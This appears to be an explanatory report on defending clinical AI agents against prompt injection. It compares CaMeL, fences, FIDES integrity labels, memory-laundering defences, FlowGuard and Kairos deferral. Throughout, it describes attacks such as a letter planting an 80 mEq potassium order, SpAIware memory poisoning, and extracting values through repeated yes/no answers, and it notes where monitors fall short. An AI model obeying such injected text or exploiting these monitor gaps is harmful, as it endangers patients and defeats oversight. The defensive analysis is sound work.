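*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that follows the code-then-execute pattern.

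1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. It doesn't see the contents of any document.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time. When a line names a tool, the interpreter calls the tool and stores the result.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it returns the fact in a set format. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it might extract client names from an email, for example.
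4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, using tags that record where each value came from.

Only the program can call a tool, so text in a letter can't add a call. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that the design assumes the user's request is safe. If a clinician pasted a paragraph from an outside letter into the request, the planning model would read it, and an instruction in that paragraph could end up in the program.

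### The potassium order as a program

For the potassium request, a planning model might write the program below. The tool names are invented. The last order is the follow-up blood test from the MedAgentBench version of the task.

```
k = latest_lab_result(patient, "potassium")

if k.value < 3.5 and k.age_hours <= 24:
    tenths = 35 - round(k.value * 10)
    order_oral_potassium(patient, dose_meq = tenths * 10)
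    order_blood_test(patient, "potassium")
else:
    tell_clinician("No potassium ordered", k.value)
```

With a result of 3.2, the program orders 30 mEq. It never opens the outside clinic's letter, so the planted sentence has no effect.

Ignoring letters has its own danger, because one of them may report kidney disease. The clinician could ask the agent to check, and the planning model could put these lines before the order:

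```
letters = outside_letters(patient)
kidney  = quarantined_model("Do these letters report kidney disease?",
                            letters, answer = yes_or_no)
if kidney == "yes":
    tell_clinician("Possible kidney disease, no potassium ordered")
    stop()
```

Now a letter can influence only one answer, and neither a "yes" nor a "no" can produce an order for 80 mEq. A false "yes" delays the potassium until the clinician looks, and a false "no" leads to the same 30 mEq order the program would have made without reading the letters.

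But suppose the clinician had asked the agent to follow the outside clinic's advice on potassium. The planning model could reasonably write this:

```
dose = quarantined_model("What potassium dose do these letters advise?",
                         letters, answer = number)
order_oral_potassium(patient, dose_meq = dose)
```

These steps are just as fixed, but they result in an order for 80 mEq. CaMeL could block the order only through its policy on where values come from. Fixing the steps protects the dose when the program calculates it from sources the attacker can't reach, but a planning model might not write such a program. A hospital could reduce this uncertainty by keeping reviewed programs for common requests. Tallam and Miller propose reusing plans to save time and money, and reuse would also let a pharmacist check each program once, before anyone relies on it.

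Reviewed programs would also help with requirements about the whole run, such as "Every potassium order must eventually lead to a follow-up test." *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL's policies evaluate one moment at a time and can't naturally express such requirements. Although a policy can refuse a bad call, it can't detect that a required call was never made. A reviewer who reads the program can see whether it includes the follow-up test, and *CaMeLoT* proposes checking these requirements automatically with temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

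### How much work the agent still completes

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated software, such as banking, with injections planted in the data. Its simplest defence is a tool filter, in which the model first chooses the tools it needs for the task and the software disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested the filter on 576 attacked banking runs with the model DeepSeek-chat. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. Without any defence, it completed 86.6%, and just 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The filter prevented about 25 successful attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about 355.

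A program can express more than a list of tools, so CaMeL should lose less task performance, but accounts of how much it loses vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, though their citation for it leads to an unrelated paper. Later tests found much lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports 40.4% for CaMeL and 87.0% for an undefended agent.

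Both of those papers present rival systems, and SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it. The choice of model probably matters too, because the planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data. The security results are more consistent than the completion rates, with almost no attacks getting through in any of these tests.

Some of the lost work may be due to policy checks on values rather than to fixing the steps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks, and switching the checks on halved the share of tasks it completed. A hospital could use a fixed program with looser checks so that the agent could complete more tasks. The hospital would then depend on other safeguards, such as the dose formula in the monitor, to catch a value that came from a letter.

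CaMeL is also slower and more expensive than a single model. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a task with many documents could need more.

### Fences

A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws certain tools just before untrusted text reaches the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies fences with a mathematical framework called PlanTERS. The framework covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted text, but whose model may still attempt extra calls while the plan runs.

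In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages. The email could tell the model to fetch an address on the attacker's site that includes the account number. If the model does so, the attacker can read the number in the site's log. A fence would withdraw the fetching tool when the agent requests the email. The model could still attempt the fetch, but the monitor would block it.

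Dongol compares three plans for an agent that reads an untrusted email and a private value and also calls a lock, which withdraws its ability to send messages. The agent has to call the lock before it reads the email, because the model may obey an instruction in the email at any point after reading it.

| Order of steps | What an injected message could reveal |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the private value, lock | The private value |
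| Read the email, lock, read the private value | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Lock, read the email, read the private value | Nothing |

If every document passes through the monitor on its way to the model, a restriction enforced by the monitor automatically takes effect before the model reads untrusted text.

### Relative security and the fence theorem

Dongol must define a secure agent in order to state what a fence guarantees. A strict definition would require that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. That would rule out useful agents, such as an assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting.

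Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. More precisely, whenever an attacker can tell two possible values of the private data apart by watching the real agent, some input must also let the attacker tell them apart by watching the reference agent.

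If an email that isn't a meeting request tells the assistant to send the calendar and the assistant obeys, relative security still holds, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. An email that gets the assistant to include a password reset code violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

Under the fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool an injection can call. This holds whatever the agent's plan is and whichever wording the model treats as an instruction. Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, verified the theorem, so the main question for a hospital is whether its own system meets the assumptions.

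Some assumptions concern the attack. Each injection makes a single tool call, and when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on private data or on the monitor's earlier replies. The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Without the first assumption, an injection might overwrite a stored value instead of making a call. Dongol shows that the plan's own permitted message can then carry the private data out, and the fence won't stop it. In the potassium case, the equivalent attack would change the stored dose from 30 to 80 and let the planned order go ahead.

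Other assumptions concern the software. A trusted interpreter must run the plan, and every read and tool call must pass through the monitor. The attacker must not be able to see any effect of a refusal. The attacker must also be unable to write to any source that the system treats as trusted. Dongol gives the example of a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, which violates this assumption. A signed progress note containing two paragraphs pasted from a discharge letter would also violate it.

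The theorem limits leaks, but it doesn't by itself guarantee the integrity of a record, because Dongol places hijacking outside the framework's scope. In hijacking, an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. A dangerous agent can even be relatively secure. Suppose the potassium agent has no fence, reads the letter and orders 80 mEq, and the attacker can't see the hospital's orders. The agent is relatively secure because the attacker has learned nothing.

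### A fence around the record

A fence can still protect a record, but the reason needs a separate argument. Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool that can change the record before the agent reads its first untrusted text, and doesn't return them during the run. Now compare two runs that differ only in the outside letter, which is honest in one and contains the 80 mEq sentence in the other. Until the letter arrives, the model has received the same text in both runs, so with the same random choices it has made the same writes. Afterwards it can't make any. If *W(L)* is the list of writes the agent makes when the letter is *L*, then for any two letters

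*W(L)* = *W(L′)*.

This holds no matter how persuasive the letter is, or how many calls the model attempts and when. The writes may still be wrong, because the model can make mistakes even without an attacker.

In proving the fence theorem, Dongol also shows that each run of the fenced agent matches a run of the reference agent that makes the same permitted calls. This is more than a theorem about leaks requires, but it still depends on the fence theorem's assumptions about injections.

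The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the agent must lose its ability to write before it reads any untrusted text, including text that looks trustworthy, such as a paragraph pasted into a staff note. A cautious hospital would treat all free text as untrusted, and any structured entry from outside the hospital. The agent could then read little more than the hospital's own laboratory results and measurements before losing its ability to write.

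The hospital also has to identify every tool that can change something. It can't block every POST request, because some harmless searches use POST too. Messages to other agents should be restricted in the same way if those agents can write, as should the agent's long-term memory, if it has one. As with read-only access, a misled agent can still recommend a wrong dose to the clinician.

The fence also blocks legitimate writes, so the sequence of steps matters. The potassium agent can fetch the result, order 30 mEq and then read the letters, but it can't place the order after reading them. Dongol found a similar effect with a budget, a rule that limits how many times an agent may use a tool. If a hospital allowed one potassium order per run and the agent read the letter first, an injected order for 80 mEq could use up the budget, and the monitor would then refuse the planned 30 mEq. If the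 agent placed the planned order first, the monitor would refuse the injected one.

An agent that works through many charts needs its write tools back for each new patient. Returning them while an old letter is still in the model's input is unsafe, because the model may follow instructions in that letter during the next patient's task. Dongol's solution restores the tools only when a new session begins and the model's input is empty. This can fail if the agent has memory that persists between sessions. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT, a web page or document caused the model to save an instruction to its long-term memory, which the service then loaded into every later conversation. If an agent keeps notes from earlier patients, the monitor has to treat loading those notes as another untrusted read.

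### When the agent has to read first

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant loses little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an untrusted email contains. In medicine, however, a clinician often opens a letter to find out what to do next.

Some decisions can come after reading without causing a problem. The potassium program decides whether to place an order based on a laboratory result, and its author could write both branches in advance. Fixed programs could probably handle most of MedAgentBench's other conditional tasks for the same reason. PhysicianBench would be harder because the agent learns what the chart contains as it works.

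An agent's steps are hard to fix in advance when free text from outside determines the action. In the invented examples below, a plan can fix less as more of the decision depends on the letter.

| Task | What the plan can fix | What comes from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replace potassium by the clinician's formula | All the steps and the formula | Nothing |
| Withhold potassium if a letter reports kidney disease | All the steps and both outcomes | One yes-or-no answer |
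| Sort a referral by urgency | The possible categories | The category |
| Arrange the tests that a discharge letter requests | The permitted tests and their maximum number | Which tests, and when |
| Update the medication list after a hospital stay | The patient and the type of entry | The drugs, the doses, and what to stop |

In the second and third tasks, an attacker can choose among outcomes that the plan already contains but can't add one. Designers can make that choice less dangerous by arranging the branches so that a letter can only stop an order or send it to a clinician, never create one. But stopping an order can also hurt a patient, even if every entry in the chart is correct. For example, a planted sentence could make the program withhold potassium from someone who needs it, and the alert might sit unread until morning.

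Another option is to let the agent revise its plan. Del Rosario and colleagues note that a fixed plan is a liability if it is flawed and the agent cannot replace it. But the planning model usually needs information about what went wrong, and an error message or search result may contain the injection. The software could return only a fixed code, such as "no result found", which carries no outside text but gives the planning model less information. It could also apply Progent's rule for permissions and accept a revision automatically only if it removes possible actions. Neither approach would let the agent add a test in response to a request in a discharge letter.

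Benchmarks with predictable tasks can hide this drop in task completion. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of "dynamic" tasks. The undefended model, GPT-4o, completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defended agents stayed above 50% on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks every defence that used GPT-4o scored well below the undefended model. The comparison covers several kinds of defence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the steps, and none of its tasks can represent work on a medical record.

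A fence would prevent the last two tasks in the table, since they require the agent to write after reading. A fixed program could carry them out. It could open the discharge letter, have a quarantined model list the drugs and doses, and make one entry for each drug. No sentence in the letter could make that program access another patient's chart or order a scan. But the letter is the only source for the new doses, so the program would copy a planted dose into the medication list just as it would a real one.

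## Can a write be judged by where its values came from?

The monitor could refuse a dose copied from a discharge letter if the software kept a record of where the dose came from. An integrity label is such a record, a tag that shows whether an untrusted source may have influenced a piece of data. The software passes the labels along as the agent works, and the monitor checks them before each write. CaMeL's tags on values serve the same purpose inside a fixed program.

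### Biba's rules

Integrity labels are much older than language models. Kenneth Biba proposed rules for them in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, and Narisetty and colleagues apply two of his rules to agents:

- A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data.
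- A program may not write to anything above its own level.

Suppose an agent starts at the same level as the hospital's medication orders. When it opens an outside letter, it drops to the letter's level and can no longer place an order. The letter's wording makes no difference, because neither rule depends on it. The agent can still write to records at its new level, such as a list of unverified claims.

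### The label of a potassium dose

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system on this principle at Microsoft and called it FIDES. For integrity it uses two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Anything the agent produces from several inputs takes the worst label among them. If ⊔ means "combined with", then

T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U.

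A tool call has one label for the model's decision to make the call, *ℓ*(call), and one for each argument, *ℓ*(*a*₁) to *ℓ*(*aₙ*). The strict rule for a call with real consequences is

allow if and only if *ℓ*(call) ⊔ *ℓ*(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*(*aₙ*) = T.

The decision needs its own label because a letter could lead the model to place an order even if every value in the order came from elsewhere. FIDES gives the model's output the worst label of everything the model received, without trying to work out which passages influenced it.

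The table shows the result for the potassium order when the model proposes the dose.

| Input to the model | Letter unopened | Letter opened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's request | T | T |
| Laboratory result, 3.2 mmol/L | T | T |
| Outside clinic's letter | – | U |
| **Label of the dose** | **T** | **U** |
| **Verdict on the order** | Allow | Block |

The verdict in the last column is the same whether the model follows the planted sentence and proposes 80 mEq or ignores it and proposes the correct 30. Labels also miss the model's own errors. If it never opens the letter but misplaces the decimal point and proposes 300 mEq, the dose is labeled trusted and the order passes. The monitor's dose formula would block both wrong orders and allow the right one, so labels add little where a formula exists. They are more useful for the many drugs and chart entries without a formula.

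### Keeping the letter out of the planner's sight

In an ordinary agent loop, every result goes into the model's input and stays there. Once the agent has read one letter, the whole input is untrusted, so the monitor must refuse every later write. This has the same effect as a fence and prevents the same useful work.

FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. As in the dual LLM pattern, the software stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. But FIDES hides only the parts of a result that have a worse label than the planner's current input. With an email, the planner might receive a trusted timestamp and the name of a variable that holds the body. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the planner chooses its steps as it goes.

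The potassium task could then run as follows:

1. The planner fetches the laboratory result and sees 3.2 mmol/L, which is trusted.
2. It fetches the outside letters and receives only a variable name.
3. It asks a quarantined model whether the letters report kidney disease, and allows only yes or no as the answer.
4. It looks at the answer, which is "no", and orders 30 mEq.

Strictly, the answer in step 4 is untrusted and should block the order. Costa and colleagues therefore add the data's type to its label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject untrusted free text, because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. If the planner itself opens the letter, its input becomes untrusted and it can't place the order.

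This exception is safe only if the number of answers is small. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though two answers together can distinguish four outcomes. Seven answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128, enough to identify any whole-number dose from 0 to 127 mEq. A planner that needed the clinic's advised dose but couldn't read it might ask "Is it more than 40?" and keep narrowing the range. A hospital could prevent this by limiting the number of such answers per task.

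### What the FIDES tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary loop and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, after the team removed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either design, so hiding text mainly affects how many tasks the agent can still complete. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each design completed with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The last row is a simple average of the four above it.

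| Tasks | Ordinary loop | Ordinary loop with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Checks lowered the ordinary loop's score by about 40 percentage points. FIDES recovered 16 of those points with o1 but only 8 with GPT-4o, which often mixed up the variables. A newer model might recover more, but some of the loss is intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks these for the same reason it would block an agent from following instructions in a discharge letter.

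The zero successful attacks are weaker evidence for a medical record than they appear, because the tested policy was looser than the strict rule. It checked the label of the decision to make a call but ignored the labels of the arguments. A planner that had never read the letter could therefore put "the dose in the letter" into an order as a variable, and the order for 80 mEq would pass. For some tools, including the one that creates calendar events, the policy also allowed calls in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing. One of the attacks that Costa and colleagues removed from the count had created a calendar event with no participants. That event may be harmless, but the same exception applied to drug orders would allow an unwanted order that could harm a patient, since it also leaks nothing.

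The tests also didn't cover the yes-or-no exception as designed, because they left out the software that forces an answer into its format. The labels were as accurate as possible because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a hospital has no list of the attacks it will face.

### Copying an allergy from a letter

So far, the safe course has been to keep the letter's values out of the write. Now suppose a letter from an outside hospital reports that a patient had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after taking penicillin in 2019. The patient's chart lists no allergies, and the clinician asks the agent to add this one.

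The value is untrusted and the allergy list is trusted, so the strict rule refuses the write. Hiding the letter doesn't help, because the variable that holds "penicillin" keeps the letter's untrusted label. The looser policy from the FIDES tests would allow the write, but it would also allow a planted allergy. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this, where untrusted data must determine the action, the deepest open problem for such defences.

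The usual answer is endorsement, a deliberate step by which a trusted person or check raises data from untrusted to trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adopts a principle from earlier security research that only someone already trusted on the matter may endorse data, and that nothing in the data itself counts as endorsement. A stamp reading "verified by pharmacy" therefore doesn't make a letter trusted. A pharmacist could endorse a claim about which drugs the hospital dispensed, and a doctor who has questioned the patient could endorse the penicillin reaction. A receptionist could confirm that the letter came from the other hospital's address, but not that its contents are true.

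An endorser should know which claim they are confirming. A clinician who compares the proposed entry with the letter can confirm that the agent copied the letter correctly. The clinician would notice if the agent had written "penicillamine", a different drug, but not if the letter was false or about another patient. To endorse the allergy itself, the clinician needs evidence from outside the letter, such as the patient's own account, an allergy test or the other hospital's original notes.

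Louck's system, TMA-NM, accepts two kinds of endorsement. The first is a user's approval of one exact action, which works once and is void if any value later changes. For the allergy, the approval would cover this patient, penicillin and anaphylaxis, and the agent couldn't reuse it for another drug. The second is agreement between at least two independent trusted sources. The sources must have separate identities and management, and must not draw on the same underlying data. Two letters that repeat the same referral would fail this test, as would a letter and a progress note copied from it.

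Louck tested how much the independence of sources matters by letting an attacker take over trusted sources, using three models. No attack succeeded with only one compromised source. When the attacker controlled two sources that shared an origin, attacks succeeded in 67% of cases if the monitor only counted sources and in none if it checked for the shared origin. Attacks also succeeded in 67% of cases when the two compromised sources were independent, and in none when the monitor required a third source. A clinic may rarely have two independent trusted records of one reaction in 2019, so a person would have to handle most allergies from letters.

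Meanwhile, the patient could receive penicillin. Under Biba's rules, a lowered agent may still write to something at its own level, which offers a way to reduce this danger. FHIR allergy entries have a verification status, such as "unconfirmed" or "confirmed". The agent could add the penicillin allergy as unconfirmed, with a link to the letter, and leave confirming it to someone with evidence. This works only if the allergy checker warns about unconfirmed entries too.

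A false allergy also causes harm, for instance by denying a patient the best antibiotic, but a clinician who sees a warning can ask about it. If an agent deletes a real allergy, no warning appears. A hospital could therefore let an agent add unconfirmed allergies from letters but require endorsement before the agent removes an entry based on a letter's "no known allergies".

### Labels for common chart sources

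Someone has to decide which label each source gets. The labels below are suggestions for a monitor that protects order and allergy records, not findings from a study.

| Source | Label | Reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory feed | Trusted, for the result, unit and time | It arrives from an authenticated system that outsiders can't edit | If staff swap two blood samples, a wrong result arrives with a trusted label |
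| Signed order | Trusted, as a record of what the clinician ordered | The clinician's account had to sign it | The clinician may have signed an agent's draft without checking it |
| Patient message | Untrusted | Anyone with the patient's login can write it | The patient may be the only person who knows about a past reaction |
| Outside document | Untrusted | The hospital can't vouch for the author | It may contain true facts that appear nowhere else in the chart |
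| Copied note | Untrusted | A staff member signed it, but other people wrote parts of it | The software may see only the signer, and so can't pick it out from other notes |

Copied notes cause the most trouble. If the record doesn't show which passages a doctor pasted, the hospital has to label every free-text note as untrusted or accept that some outside text will be trusted. Software can avoid some of the loss by labeling fields separately. For example, a laboratory entry might have a trusted number and an untrusted comment.

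Everything else depends on these first labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, as deployed, trusts unlabeled data by default, so connecting a new document source without labeling it could let outsiders influence what is written to the record. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would block legitimate work, but staff would notice and report the problem. Louck's monitor assigns labels based on the authenticated channel the data arrived through, never on the text. This prevents a letter from being labeled a laboratory result because of its wording, but an attacker who takes over a trusted channel can still send false data that will be labeled trusted.

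Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, though they caution that this may weaken the guarantee. Passing this check would be a poor reason to trust a clinical letter, since the detectors that Sakib and colleagues tested often missed false clinical opinions.

### Flows through branches

A letter can decide a dose without supplying the number. Suppose a program asks a quarantined model what dose the letters advise, stores the answer as `advised`, and continues like this:

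```
if advised > 50:
    dose = 80
else:
    dose = 30
order_oral_potassium(patient, dose_meq = dose)
```

Both possible doses are constants in a trusted program. If the software tracks values only through copying and calculation, it treats `dose` as trusted, even though the letter's contents determined which constant was used. Security researchers call this kind of influence an implicit flow.

FIDES deals with one common form of this problem. Once a planner reads untrusted text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted too. But the guarantee Costa and colleagues prove covers only direct data flows, not how data affects which tools the agent calls. This gap matters most when a policy makes an exception for short answers, as in the kidney question, or when ordinary code does the branching.

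Software could close the gap by adding a condition's label to everything that happens because of that condition. The dose above would then be untrusted, and the monitor would refuse the order. But it would also refuse the correct 30 mEq order in the kidney program, where a letter could stop the order but not change it. Costa and colleagues judge full protection against such flows too restrictive because it would effectively forbid most writes after a sensitive read. A person who reviews the program in advance can tell the two orders apart, which the labels can't, and allow a branch on untrusted data if every outcome is acceptable.

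### Notes that lose their labels

Suppose that on Monday the agent reads the outside letter while summarising the chart, and rewords its planted sentence in a saved note that reads "Low potassium: replace with 80 mEq." On Thursday a clinician asks for a potassium replacement, and the agent loads the note in a new session. If the software treats the agent's own notes as trusted, the instruction no longer carries the letter's label, and the order for 80 mEq passes every label check.

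Louck calls this laundering and describes two more routes. A trusted tool may repeat untrusted text, as when the hospital's own search service returns a passage from the letter. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another. TMA-NM counters all three by recording where each item came from when the agent stores it, and by labeling anything made from an untrusted item as untrusted, even if a reliable tool produced it.

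Louck compared this defence with other kinds on eight models, using tasks from 12 fields, including healthcare. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action. "Laundered" is the average over the three routes.

| Defence | Planted text, direct | Planted text, laundered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each note came from | 0% | 47% |
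| Labels within a single session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Louck represented each rival with simplified rules. The single-session row stands for CaMeL and FIDES and treats everything in memory as clean, so it was bound to fail when the attack came from memory. But in Costa and colleagues' formal model, data that a tool writes to storage gets a label. The row therefore shows what happens when a memory store drops its labels, and a hospital could avoid that failure by keeping them.

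TMA-NM's own zero attack success rates follow from its rule, which refuses any important action based on an untrusted value without endorsement, so its effect on legitimate work is more informative. It allowed every legitimate action that independent trusted sources supported, but sent every action that rested on an untrusted source alone to the user for confirmation. In a related test, removing the two-source route cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%. The labels also persisted in Mem0, a memory product that rewrites notes as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it.

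In some of the tests, TMA-NM matched text to identify which stored item had supplied a value. An attacker could evade this by disguising the value, for example by describing a dose as "twice forty". Louck says the proper remedy is to track each value through the software, but leaves this to future work.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi et al., 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Anything a language model writes gets the lowest level of authority, even if the model read only trusted data, and only the owner can raise it. Under this rule, a potassium dose that the model worked out would not have enough authority for an order, but a dose that ordinary code calculated from the laboratory result could. This would stop both the mistaken 300 mEq dose and the planted 80.

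ClawMMU also allows an owner to withdraw a source. Each source has a counter, and every note records the counter values of its sources. If the outside clinic reports that it sent the letter to the wrong hospital, a clinician revokes the letter, which raises its counter from 0 to 1. When the agent next loads Monday's note, the 0 recorded there no longer matches, so the software stops relying on the note's stored label. This also works for copies and backups that nobody could find and delete, but it can't cancel an order that the agent has already placed.

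Each tool in the design has a reviewed list that marks which arguments need a trusted source and which can come from anywhere. Hu and colleagues consider a wrong "from anywhere" mark the main remaining risk. For example, if a reviewer gave that mark to the free-text comment in a medication order, the pharmacist could see "increase to 80 mEq" from a letter in the comment while the dose field correctly showed 30. Hu and colleagues haven't yet built ClawMMU, so they have no figures for how often an owner would have to approve something. The design also assumes that each item has one owner, but a chart has many contributors.

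Persistent labels would also protect the earlier potassium condition from a false laboratory result added by the agent itself. If the agent had read the letter before adding the result, the result would stay labeled untrusted, and the monitor could refuse to calculate a dose from it.

### Labels inside the database

A label in one agent's software gives no protection when a second agent reads the same chart without it. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, argue that the database itself should enforce the rules for every agent that uses it. Their prototype, FlowGuard, adds an administrator's conditions to each query before the database runs it.

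To prevent prompt injection with FlowGuard, Summers and colleagues give every row a field that shows whether it has been checked. Rows that users or agents write start as unchecked, and a validation step can change that. A rule on each table then removes any result that depends on an unchecked row, so an unchecked note written on Monday would never reach an agent on Thursday. In early speed tests with a different, simpler rule, FlowGuard added almost no delay to most queries, but Summers and colleagues report no tests against attacks.

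Silently removing rows carries the same risk as permissions that hide entries, because an agent wouldn't see the unconfirmed penicillin allergy. Its later searches would also leave out its own potassium order, so it might order a second dose. FlowGuard can instead stop the whole query with an error. This prevents the agent from mistaking a hidden entry for a missing one, but may leave it unable to continue.

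The same system can control how an entry changes. In one example, a user account's status can change to "verified" only from "created", and another rule looks up the role of the person running the query. A hospital could combine the two so that only a clinician's account can change an allergy from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed". The agent could then propose the penicillin allergy but not confirm it.

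FlowGuard checks one query at a time, and Summers and colleagues leave open how to track data across a series of queries and other tools. If the agent opens the scanned letter in a separate document viewer, the database has no record of it and can't distinguish the resulting order for 80 mEq from any other. The database would need the agent's current label along with the request to apply Biba's second rule to that order.

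## When should a write wait for approval, and who should give it?

An integrity label shows that an outside letter influenced a write, but not whether the write is correct. The penicillin allergy in the letter may be real, and if the monitor blocks the write, the patient may receive penicillin. The hospital can instead hold the write until someone has looked at more evidence. It then has to decide which writes to hold and who may release them.

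### What current products leave to the clinician

In February 2026, two major US record vendors launched tools that propose orders. On 2 February, Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent, which listens to a visit and drafts the note, would also draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reports that the agent will also draft referrals and follow-up appointments, and that a physician reviews and approves the drafts. Two days later, Epic released AI Charting, which listens during visits, drafts notes and suggests orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

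In August, Oracle's agent also began to suggest billing codes. TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features* reports that clinicians confirm the codes before submitting them and remain responsible for reviewing, editing and signing notes. According to these accounts, Oracle's agent does not finalise orders, notes or billing codes by itself, and Epic's tool suggests orders but does not place them.

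The drafts can still contain outside text. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) says the agent uses the patient's history and earlier orders to propose doses and tests. For hospital patients, Oracle says the agent also uses previous days' notes and consultants' recommendations. If one of those notes contains a paragraph pasted from an outside letter, a dose planted in that paragraph could reach the draft, and the clinician's review would be the main protection.

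US federal conditions for hospitals in the Medicare programme (42 CFR 482.24) have also long required the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to authenticate every order promptly. This includes spoken orders, which a nurse may carry out before the doctor signs. The rule doesn't by itself make an order wait for a signature, so a hospital that wants an agent's orders to wait must build the delay into its software.

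Requiring clinicians to sign orders may also miss actions outside the record. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that since October Epic's agents can use Connectors to get information from other companies' apps and perform tasks in them. Connectors also works with agents that hospitals build in Epic's Agent Factory, which Epic plans to make widely available in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. A task in another app might take effect without becoming an order for a clinician to sign. Before connecting an app, a hospital would need to find out which of the app's tasks wait for approval.

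### Release, refuse or defer

A monitor that can only allow or block an action has to decide at once, often before it has enough evidence. *Kairos* adds a third option, defer. The monitor holds the action while the agent continues working, and someone decides on it before it becomes irreversible.

In the paper's example, an agent is setting up a software project from a guide that an outsider wrote. One step is to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Legitimate guides often include this step too, so refusing every such script would disrupt ordinary work. Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The monitor blocks the message, and the attempt gives the approver a good reason to discard the script.

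For each action, the monitor asks three questions in order:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, the monitor refuses.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, the monitor releases the action. Otherwise it defers the action to an approver, which can be a person, a program or a language model. The approver decides only deferred actions and can't overturn a refusal.

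How the monitor holds an action depends on what the action affects. The clinical examples in the table are invented.

| Type of action | How Kairos holds it | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| A change to stored data | Applies it to a copy that only the agent sees | An edit to a care plan |
| A message whose reply the agent doesn't need | Keeps the message back and gives the agent a stand-in reply | A portal message to a patient |
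| A request whose answer the agent needs | Can't hold it, so the approver decides before it goes out | A query to an outside pharmacy about past prescriptions |

Nobody can reliably take back a message or request once it has gone to an outside party, so the monitor in Kairos holds it for approval before it is sent. The monitor also holds later actions that might depend on it, and the approver accepts or refuses them together. If the approver refuses, the monitor discards the changes and tells the agent. The agent has to be told because the model's input may still contain a stand-in reply saying that the action succeeded, and Kairos can't erase that input.

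### What deferring achieved in tests

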